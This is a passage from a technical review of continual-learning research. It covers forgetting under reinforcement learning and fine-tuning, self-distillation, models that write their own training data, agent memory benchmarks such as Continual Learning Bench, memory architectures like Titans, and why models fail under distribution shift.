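These experiments support the KL predictor less strongly, with a correlation of 0.52 between D(π₀‖π) and forgetting. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but of the two SFT methods, the one with the smaller divergence did not always forget less. When a Qwen model was trained on general knowledge, SFT on its own initial answers produced a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while SFT on the larger model's answers produced a divergence of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9 points. The measure is therefore better at separating reinforcement learning from SFT than at ranking versions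 of SFT.

### Do negative examples matter?

Besides training on the model's own answers, reinforcement learning can lower the probability of wrong ones, whereas SFT trains only on examples to imitate. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, in models that handle both images and text. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal say that Lai's group attributes this advantage to training against wrong answers, while Chen, Razin and colleagues say the group attributes it to a stabilising effect of the way the algorithm weights each answer.

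Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested the role of negative examples on the chemistry task with four methods:

| Method | Source of answers | Uses wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Current model | No |
| SimPO | Fixed dataset | Yes |
| SFT | Fixed dataset | No |

1–0 Reinforce had a trade-off similar to GRPO's, and SimPO's was similar to SFT's, so the source of the answers mattered more than whether training included wrong ones. Chen, Razin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers as GRPO does. REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. Removing GRPO's penalty for diverging from the initial model made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

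Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues simulated a model's outputs as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one that had to move to a new target. Reinforcement learning moved the second curve and left the first almost unchanged, but began to damage the first when the target was farther away. In a version with only one curve, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT. Its advantage over SFT may therefore depend on how close the model already is to the new behaviour. *CFA* (2026) proposes a method for reducing the remaining forgetting.

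### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but many datasets contain only demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, developed a way to learn from these on-policy. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), relies on in-context learning, the ability of a model to change its behaviour in response to its input without any change to its weights. One model serves as both teacher and student:

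1. Take a question x and a demonstration c of a good answer.
2. Give the student only x, and let it write a response y.
3. Give the teacher both x and c, with an instruction to answer in its own way. For each position in y, compute the teacher's probabilities for the next token.
4. Update the student so that its probabilities move toward the teacher's.
5. Move the teacher's weights a small part of the way, such as 2%, toward the student's.

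The loss is the divergence between the two, averaged over responses that the student writes:

L = D(student‖teacher) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_T(y|x, c))].

Here π is the student and π_T is the teacher. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the log-ratio of teacher to student is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which acts as a positive reward for that token. In practice, the opposite direction, D(teacher‖student) at each token, worked best. The student still generated the responses, so training remained on-policy.

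The method works only if the demonstration makes the teacher better without moving it far from the base model. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues checked both conditions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool use. The model chose the right tool call in 42% of cases without demonstrations and in 100% with them. The reasoning was also valid in all 50 responses they inspected by hand. The KL divergence from the base model, D(π‖π₀), was 0.68 nats for the teacher and 1.26 nats for a model trained with SFT on the same demonstrations.

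The next table gives accuracy on each new task and the average score on six older benchmarks, all in per cent. The base model averaged 65.5 on the older benchmarks.

| New task | Base, new | SFT, new | SFT, old | SDFT, new | SDFT, old |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

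SDFT learned more than SFT and forgot much less, although some losses don't show in the averages. After chemistry training, the instruction-following score fell from 74.3 to 66.8 with SDFT and to 35.3 with SFT.

The researchers also trained one model on all three tasks in turn. With SDFT, it learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with SFT, its performance on each skill dropped soon after training moved to the next task.

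Part of SDFT's benefit comes from training on-policy, not just from having a good teacher. When the student trained on a fixed set of responses from the same teacher, it did better than with ordinary SFT but worse than with SDFT.

SDFT can also teach a model new facts. One experiment used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. The model trained with SDFT answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for SFT and 9% for next-token training on the articles. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT reached 98% and SFT 80%.

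SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. The student can also pick up phrases such as "Based on the text", which make sense only for the teacher because the student isn't given a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevents this.

### The problem with confident teachers

Self-distillation can harm reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. On hard problems, these models often express doubt, go back and try another approach, but a teacher that already has the solution rarely needs to do this.

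In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's responses to 100 maths problems with and without a full solution in its input. Without the solution, responses averaged 13,054 tokens and included about 183 words of doubt or checking, such as "wait" and "maybe". With it, they averaged 1,873 tokens and included about nine such words.

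They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of one kind or the other. Accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and to 20.2% after training on the solution-guided ones. Training a model on its own correct answers can therefore make it worse, because those answers can leave out steps that the model needs when it has no solution to follow.

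On-policy training did not remove the problem. SDPO, a method closely related to SDFT, lowered the same model's AIME accuracy by about 40% in relative terms, while GRPO raised it slightly. To test whether the loss of doubt was a cause, Kim and colleagues penalised words expressing doubt during GRPO training. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO.

Short, confident answers can still help on narrow tasks. The chemistry dataset on which SDPO had done well contains only six main types of problem, so a model can learn a reliable procedure for each. When Kim and colleagues trained on up to 128 maths questions, SDPO quickly raised scores on those questions and cut response length by up to a factor of eight. With 512 questions, the shorter responses began to hurt its performance relative to GRPO. Its scores on unseen competition problems stayed below the base model's,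 even with the full training set of about 14,000 questions.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that self-distillation using maths solutions lowered the accuracy of all five reasoning models they trained. The largest drop was from 37.2% to 30.8%, and the smallest from 61.2% to 60.4%. To separate the effect of the solution from that of on-policy training, they trained the weakest model with a larger teacher. Its accuracy rose to 39.2% when the teacher received only the question, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher also received the solution. When a model was its own teacher, giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution.

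The harm also depended on how long the responses were allowed to be. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the original models or better. They fell behind mainly at limits of 32,000 tokens or more, where the original models benefited from longer reasoning.

These results limit the case for SDFT but do not contradict its results on forgetting. Most SDFT experiments used a chatbot that does not produce long reasoning, and the six older benchmarks did not test such reasoning. In the one experiment with a reasoning model, SDFT raised accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, while SFT on demonstrations without full reasoning lowered it to 23.5%. That experiment did not include difficult problems from other fields. Kaur and colleagues did not test continual learning.

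### When the model has no good answer to learn from

Reinforcement learning requires the model to succeed at least occasionally. Suppose one in 1,000 of its answers to a question is correct. A group of 64 answers, the size used in the language-model experiments in RL's Razor, then has a 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6%, chance of including at least one correct answer. If every answer is wrong, they all earn the same reward, and GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. The theorem likewise assumes that some correct answer has a probability above zero.

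A demonstration can help because the teacher does not have to find the answer alone. The base model in the natural-disaster experiment could not answer any of the questions, so it would have learned nothing from a reward for correct answers. But the teacher has to understand the demonstration. On chemistry, SDFT did worse than SFT with the three-billion-parameter Qwen, which was too weak a teacher, but four points better with seven billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also had difficulty using SDFT to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning, because SDFT keeps the model close to the base model and this task requires a large change in its usual outputs.

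### Models that write their own training data

A model can also learn to write better training material for itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, a method with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of its implications and trains a LoRA adapter on them. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without the passage in its input, and its answers are scored. In the outer loop, the model writes several lists for each passage and is then trained to write lists more like the one that led to the highest score.

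The table shows the percentage accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

After two rounds of the outer loop, the model's own text was slightly more useful to it than text from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In a second test, a one-billion-parameter Llama model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time with SEAL's outer loop and 20% without it. But settings chosen by people reached 100%, and the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

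SEAL is slow because it trains and tests a separate version of the model for every list. Each list takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round with 50 passages and five lists per passage would take two to three hours if the lists were run one after another.

SEAL also does not prevent forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on a series of passages, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined, although it did not collapse completely. The model writes its training text with the passage in its input, then learns to produce that text without the passage, so even self-written text can be far from what the model would otherwise write. SEAL's reward also covers only the current passage, so the outer loop does not favour updates that preserve what the model learned from earlier passages. To limit forgetting, *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that accepts, scales down or rejects each proposed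 update.

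## Learning through context and external memory

An AI system can also improve through in-context learning, while its weights stay fixed. Information from one task can help with the next if it appears in the model's input again. Much of this research concerns agents, models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. The software around the model, called the harness, controls what text the model receives at each step and which files it can keep.

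### Four ways to carry information forward

Suppose an agent has to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar shop database. On the third question, it discovers that the database stores electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars. It will need this fact again for the thirtieth question.

The simplest approach is to keep the full history in the input, so the model has every query, result and correction in its original form. But the model has to process the whole history at each step and find the relevant parts. The history also eventually fills the context window, which often holds between 200,000 and one million tokens.

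The agent can also write notes to itself, such as "electronics prices are in cents", which the harness adds to the input of every later task. Notes are short, and people can read and correct them. However, the agent must decide what to record before it sees the later tasks, and a wrong conclusion may remain in the notes without the evidence that would show it is wrong.

With retrieval, the harness keeps a store outside the input that can grow far beyond the context window. It typically converts each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the new question, and adds the closest entries to the input. But a question about the average cost of headphones may not retrieve the entry about cents, in which case the model has to answer without it.

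Compaction replaces the older part of a long history with a summary, usually when the context window is nearly full. The summary preserves the main decisions and the state of the work, but the agent has to rediscover any detail the summary leaves out.

Forgetting and interference occur in text memories as well as in weights. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that learns a repair rule from one kind of bug and, through a shared memory, applies it to other kinds. Larger stores also make retrieval harder. *Neuromem* (2026) tested interchangeable memory designs on three datasets and found that accuracy typically fell as the memory grew, and that questions involving time were the hardest. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's reliability can therefore change after its release even if its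 weights are frozen. A developer can find and delete a harmful rule stored as text much more easily than they can undo a change spread across billions of weights.

### Continual Learning Bench

The database example comes from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents improve with experience. The benchmark has six sequences with 301 problems in total. The problems in each sequence share a hidden structure that a model could not have learned in pretraining, and conditions change along the way.

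| Task | Problems | Hidden structure | Changes |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | 19 | Layout and conventions of the code | Second codebase after nine bugs |
| Querying a database | 40 | Table names, units and other quirks | Altered database after question 20 |
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 | All transmitters, including silent ones | More become active after scans 30 and 60 |
| Predicting patient survival | 20 | Risk factors common to five biased studies | New study every four problems |
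| Playing poker | 120 | The opponent's fixed strategy | Opponent changes four times |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | Data comes from a different store each year |

A strong model can score well without learning anything during the sequence. The researchers therefore ran every system both with its history and from a fresh start on each problem, and calculated

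gain = (r_history − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh).

Here r is the average reward and r_max is the highest possible average reward. Gain is the share of the available improvement that the system achieved by using its experience.

In the database task, a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 allowed queries that the agent used. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.5513 with its history and 0.2050 without it. The maximum score is 1, so its gain was (0.5513 − 0.2050) / (1 − 0.2050) = 43.6%.

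Average gains across the six tasks were lower. The paper's first version and the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, give different scores for the same systems, so the table shows both. Leaderboard figures are from 25 November 2026, and gains are in per cent.

| Method | Model | Gain, paper | Gain, leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history | Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | $30 |
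| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 24.1 | $39 |
| Notes | Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 18.2 | $32 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 22.4 | $18 |
| Notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | $14 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 7.7 | $63 |

Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE updates a "playbook" of lessons after every problem. Claude Code keeps one conversation and compacts it as it grows.

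Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning with the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for notes and ACE, but less clearly for Mem0. With GPT-5.4, Mem0's gain matched the full history's in the paper and exceeded it on the leaderboard, although the full history earned a higher reward in both. The paper's margins of error for the two methods' gains are also wide, at 5.9 and 9.1 points.

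Memory sometimes made an agent worse. At poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the game's unit of betting) with no memory of earlier hands, 340 with the full history, and only 115 with its own notes.

In the database task, agents often kept an early wrong belief even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Agents also overreacted to the latest result. In the sales task, one agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next round of feedback, it forecast growth of about 16% a year for the same product.

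The researchers also divided each gain into stability, the gain on the first problem after a change, when an agent can draw only on older experience, and plasticity, the gain on the problems that follow. Sonnet 4.6 with notes was the most stable system, while Claude Code and the full history were better at adapting within each new phase. GPT-5.4 with the full history showed almost no stability, so most of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

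### Whether earlier tasks contain anything useful

Continual Learning Bench guarantees that earlier experience will be useful, but in ordinary work it may not be. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares both situations in coding, research and language tasks. It uses controlled streams, in which a later task can reuse part of an earlier solution, a piece of evidence or a procedure, and naive streams, in which no such connection is guaranteed.

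Memory designs differed clearly in how well they helped agents learn on the controlled streams, but hardly differed on the naive streams. On naive streams and separate held-out tasks, memory often improved performance only slightly and sometimes lowered it. A memory system may therefore appear useless on a naive stream because there was nothing to reuse, and a system that does well on a controlled stream may still lower performance when the tasks are unrelated.

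*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working in fresh sessions with agents working through up to 20 personal-assistant tasks or 40 software issues in a single session. The tasks came from ordinary benchmarks. In the single session, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 kept about the same average accuracy, but DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points. All three produced 20–60% less output per task, partly because they reused scripts and knowledge of the code.

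Reusing scripts also repeated their mistakes. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, and the script was reused in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs that used scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. The comparison is observational, so the tasks may have differed in other ways.

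These sessions were also long enough to test whether keeping the full history helps. On the software issues, the standard setup had a 200,000-token window and summarised older material. Expanding the window to one million tokens, which left up to 900,000 tokens of raw history in the input, lowered accuracy for every model. GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points below its result in fresh sessions and Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points below, whereas both had stayed within a point of that result with the smaller window. On the assistant tasks, a 32,000-token window, which caused very frequent compaction, lowered accuracy by 2–12 points even in fresh sessions. Keeping everything worked well in Continual Learning Bench, but it does not seem to be the best choice for much longer sessions.

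### Results from newer models

In late November 2026, the Continual Learning Bench leaderboard still listed only the 12 systems from the paper, while Snorkel AI's other leaderboards included models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Other benchmarks have results for some models newer than those in the paper.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents a series of machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. The agents included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3. After a quarter of the time, agents that kept their history led those that started afresh by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol submitted slightly worse final solutions when they kept their history, by an average of 0.9 and 0.8 points respectively. In general,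 keeping their history helped agents find good solutions sooner but did not reliably lead to better ones, though most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another and must be passed in order. The researchers kept the weights frozen and let the agents retain memories and skills between tasks. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These results include feedback after a failed submission and one chance to revise it, which raised the median system's score by 5.3 points. The pass rate reflects both what a model could already do and what it learned along the way, so it is not comparable with the gain in Continual Learning Bench.

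### Networks that update a memory while they read

Some architectures store new information in a small set of weights that change as the model processes its input, while the rest of the network stays fixed. Yu Sun, Xinhao Li and colleagues introduced one version, test-time training layers, in 2024. Each layer contains a small model and updates it with a step of gradient descent for every new token or small batch of tokens. The small model learns to predict one transformed version of a token from another, so it needs no labels. Methods that adapt a classifier to shifted inputs also learn from unlabelled data during use.

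Titans, which Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google introduced at the end of 2024, adds momentum and gradual forgetting. For each token, fixed weights produce a key k and a value v, and the memory M learns to return v when it receives k. Its loss is ‖M(k) − v‖², which is large when the token is surprising. The update is

S_new = η × S_old − θ × gradient,

M_new = (1 − α) × M_old + S_new.

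S carries part of the previous update forward, θ is the step size, and α controls how quickly old content fades. The model recalls content by passing a query through the memory without updating the memory.

A memory consisting of a single number shows how this works. Suppose M and S start at 0, the key is 1 and the value is 2, so the memory should learn to return 2. The loss is (M − 2)² and its gradient is −4. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and α = 0.01, S and M both become 0.4. If the same pair appears again, the gradient is −3.2, S becomes 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52, and M becomes 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.52 = 0.916. M is now closer to 2, so a third appearance would be less surprising.

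A memory held in weights that change as the model reads stays the same size however long the text is, whereas a standard transformer has to store more for every token. The disadvantage is that the model has to compress the text to fit. Each user would also need a separate copy of the changing weights, which makes it harder for a provider to process many users' requests together.

Researchers have tested these designs mainly on small models. Sun, Li and colleagues used models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. These models' predictions kept improving as the input grew longer, while the predictions of Mamba, an efficient alternative to the transformer, stopped improving after 16,000 tokens. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, a Titans model answered over 90% of questions correctly when the relevant facts were scattered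 through a million tokens of text.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al., 2025) extended the idea. In a standard transformer, attention responds to every token but stores nothing permanently, while the feed-forward layers never change after training. The paper's design, Hope, adds a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at intermediate rates, some after every short stretch of text and others much less often. The slower blocks are meant to preserve what the faster ones would overwrite.

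In one test, the researchers replaced the feed-forward layers of a pretrained Llama 3 model with such blocks and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. The model then had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in its input. With ordinary in-context learning, a model largely lost its ability to translate the first language once the second appeared. With three update speeds, the model did almost as well as when it learned only one language. But standard transformers still recalled details from short texts better than a version of Hope without attention, and none of these experiments followed a model through months of varied work.

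### The dispute over memory and weights

Some researchers expect longer context and better notes to be enough for most practical purposes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed this possibility in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. On this view, an agent needs to remember facts about its workplace, while improvements in general ability can come from the next model release. An agent that reserves half of a one-million-token window for notes and adds 10,000 tokens a day will fill that space in 50 days. A newer model can then inherit the notes and condense them.

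*Position* (2026), which advocates combining modular memory with in-context learning, argues that an agent can store successful uses of a tool and keep improving as the available tools change. *ContinualSkillBench*, a benchmark from August 2026, provides some evidence that stronger models make better use of memory, since they benefit more reliably from maintaining a collection of skills.

Patel is more doubtful. He has cited the lack of continual learning as a main reason he expects human-level AI later than many people at leading AI companies do. In a 2025 essay, he compared learning from notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next. No instructions would let a beginner play well at the first attempt, because much of the skill comes from practice and is hard to put into words.

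Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a transformer cannot learn to imitate a learning algorithm that changes its weights over millions of steps. The transformer's own weights are fixed, so it would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes using only the temporary activity inside the network. Research on "algorithm distillation" offers a partial counterexample. Transformers trained on records of another system's learning can improve at new tasks in simple simulated environments through context alone. Agents can also save programs and files, so they do not have to hold everything they have learned in the network's temporary activity.

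Part of the disagreement is over what counts as continual learning. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) excludes a frozen model with temporary context, because such a model does not lastingly update the whole system. But it accepts that external memory can preserve information across attempts. By that standard, an agent that saves notes comes closer to continual learning than a chatbot whose conversation is discarded.

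There is little evidence from direct comparisons of in-context learning and weight updates. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that updates weights. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two, using a system that trains the model by experience replay while it stays in service. Updating the weights led to better transfer to later problems and less forgetting than in-context learning, but the comparison covered only one adversarial task.

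Supporters of memory would need to show that agents keep improving over hundreds of tasks, including at skills that are hard to write down, and that performance does not decline as the stored material grows. So far, Qin and colleagues' agents have mainly become faster. Supporters of weight updates would need to show that, with the same model and the same experience, updating the weights beats a strong memory system on several kinds of work without losing older abilities. The comparison should also include the compute and storage needed to train and keep a separate model, or at least an adapter, for each user.

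Several researchers favour a combination in which the agent first records an experience as text, and later training turns the useful parts into lasting skill. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) calls agent memory "the fast-learning half waiting for its slow-learning complement". How to check that the model has learned something general and has not just memorised the examples remains an open question. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan explored the possibility that if a model can identify the current task from its context, training can change the weights in a more targeted way and so cause less forgetting.

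Training can also teach a model to use its history better. Froger and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on assistant tasks that followed a long record of earlier work, rewarding success on both the current task and later ones. They tested it on software issues, which this training had not included. Accuracy in long sessions rose from 25.6% to 42.0%, while accuracy in fresh sessions rose only from 45.8% to 48.0%. Training on the same assistant tasks one at a time left long-session accuracy at 24.4%. Most of the improvement came from exposure to long histories, since a version trained on single tasks after such a history reached 41.3%. The weights were fixed during the test, so the model had learned a general skill of working with accumulated context that it could apply to new experience.

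## Why models fail on data unlike their training data

A model with fixed weights cannot forget, but it can still fail when its inputs change. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives a well-known example. A commercial image-recognition service correctly labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

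### Shortcut features

Training lowers the average loss, so it strengthens any feature that helps predict the labels of the training examples. Some of these features, known as shortcuts, predict the label only under the conditions in which the data was collected. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a model may learn to treat a green background as evidence of a cow and then fail to recognize cows photographed elsewhere.

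Suppose that 95% of a model's training images of cows show them on grass and 5% on sand, and that the model recognises 98% of the cows on grass and 40% of those on sand. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 40 = 95.1%, and will be about the same on a test set from the same source. If the images it sees in deployment are split evenly between grass and sand, its accuracy falls to 69%, even though only the proportion of backgrounds has changed.

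Correcting the weakness would also improve the training average only slightly, so training does little to encourage it. Raising accuracy on sand from 40% to 90% would add 25 percentage points to overall accuracy in use, where sand makes up half the examples, but only 2.5 points in training, where it makes up 5%.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the problem with two features. A core feature, such as an animal's shape, determines the label in every environment. A shortcut matches the label more often in some environments than in others. If the shortcut matches the label at a high rate throughout the training data, that data doesn't show that the shortcut is unreliable, and it may be easier for a network to learn than the core feature.

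Beery and colleagues used images from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest to measure the effect of new surroundings. Their classifier, trained on images from some of the sites, had an error rate of 19% on other days at the same sites and 41% at new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so label shift probably does not explain the increase. Cropping the images to the animals removed most of the background and lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double. Background is therefore only part of the difference between sites, which also vary in lighting and camera type.

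### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Sometimes a model needs a shortcut to get the best possible score on data like its training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have drawn on information missing from the image.

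In other cases, a model that doesn't use the shortcut would score just as well, but training does not reliably produce such a model. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Arbitrary details, such as the random starting weights, then determine how a model behaves under shift.

To demonstrate this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The table shows the average accuracy of the copies and how much accuracy varied between them (the standard deviation), both in percentage points.

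| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |

Separately trained copies of the same model were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was only weakly related to accuracy on altered ones, so choosing the copy with the best test score would not reliably select the most robust one. Larger models pretrained on 300 million images were more accurate, but their accuracy also varied more on altered images than on ordinary ones.

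D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. They made ten versions with different random weights at the start of fine-tuning and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more across versions on these images than on the standard test set. Two versions had nearly identical relations between predicted and actual risk on the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones on the new type.

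### Importance weighting

If only the mix of inputs changes, as in covariate shift, developers can in principle correct for it by giving some training examples more weight. Let p(x) be the probability of an input in training, q(x) its probability in use, and ℓ(x) the model's expected loss on it. Then

Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × ℓ(x).

The left side is the average loss in use. The right side averages the loss over the training data, weighting each example by q(x) / p(x), so training examples alone are enough to estimate the loss in use.

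In the cow example, images with grass get a weight of 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.526, and images with sand get 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. The weighted accuracy is 0.95 × 0.526 × 98 + 0.05 × 10 × 40 = 69%, which is the accuracy in use. The estimate is less precise because, in a sample of 1,000, the 50 images with sand count as much as the 950 with grass. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 190, so the weighted sample is about as informative as 190 equally weighted images.

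If the training data contains no images of sand, the weight for sand is undefined (0.5 / 0), and there are no images to apply it to. The weighted error then includes only the grass images, which contribute 0.5 × 2% = 1%. If the model still misses 60% of cows on sand, the true error is 1% + 0.5 × 60% = 31%. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the weighted loss is too low for every classifier whenever some of the data in use lies outside the training data's coverage. Their remedy requires some labelled examples from the uncovered region, which it adds directly to the training.

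Weighting can have little effect on large networks even when the data covers every case. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights changed what networks learned early in training, but that the effect faded. After enough training, the results for most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 were indistinguishable from those without weights. This is probably because a large network can bring the loss on every training example close to zero, whatever the weights. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values, restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments with consistent results.

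### Why no method can guarantee success

A short proof in Zhao's book shows that the lack of coverage is a problem for every learning method. Suppose a set of inputs, A, never occurs in training but does occur in use, and two tasks have the same correct answers except on A, where every "yes" in one task is a "no" in the other. Both tasks produce the same training data, so a learner can't tell them apart, and any answer it gives on A is wrong for one of them. If A makes up half of the inputs in use, the two error rates add up to at least 50%, so the error is at least 25% on one of the tasks.

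Guaranteeing that a model will perform well on data unlike its training data requires an assumption about how the two are related. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that it is not enough to assume the correct answer for each input stays the same. They also describe two tasks that look identical from the available data, although reweighting the training examples greatly improves learning in one and badly harms it in the other.

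Zhao also presents a result by Shai Ben-David and collaborators that sets out what would be sufficient. For a yes-or-no task, the error in use is at most the sum of three terms:

1. the model's error on the training distribution;
2. the largest change, for any two classifiers the method could produce, in how often they disagree when the inputs change;
3. the lowest combined error that any single classifier achieves on the two distributions.

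Shortcuts can make the second term large. A classifier that recognises cows by shape and one that relies on grass disagree on 5% of the cow images in training and 50% of those in use. For these images, the term is at least 45 percentage points, so low training error guarantees very little about error in use. The third term is large when the correct answers have changed, and making the training inputs more like those in use cannot reduce it.

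### Accuracy on the line

On many real datasets, accuracy changes in a regular way under distribution shift, although the theory allows almost any change. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues assembled 10,000 new images by repeating the process that had produced ImageNet's test set. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images. The most accurate model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older model, from 56.5% to 44.0%.

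The drop in accuracy on the new images came mainly from a small difference in how people had selected the old and new images. When the researchers selected only the easiest of their new images, accuracy returned almost to its original level. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, newer models should have lost more accuracy than older ones, but they lost slightly less, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

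The relation between the two scores was close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

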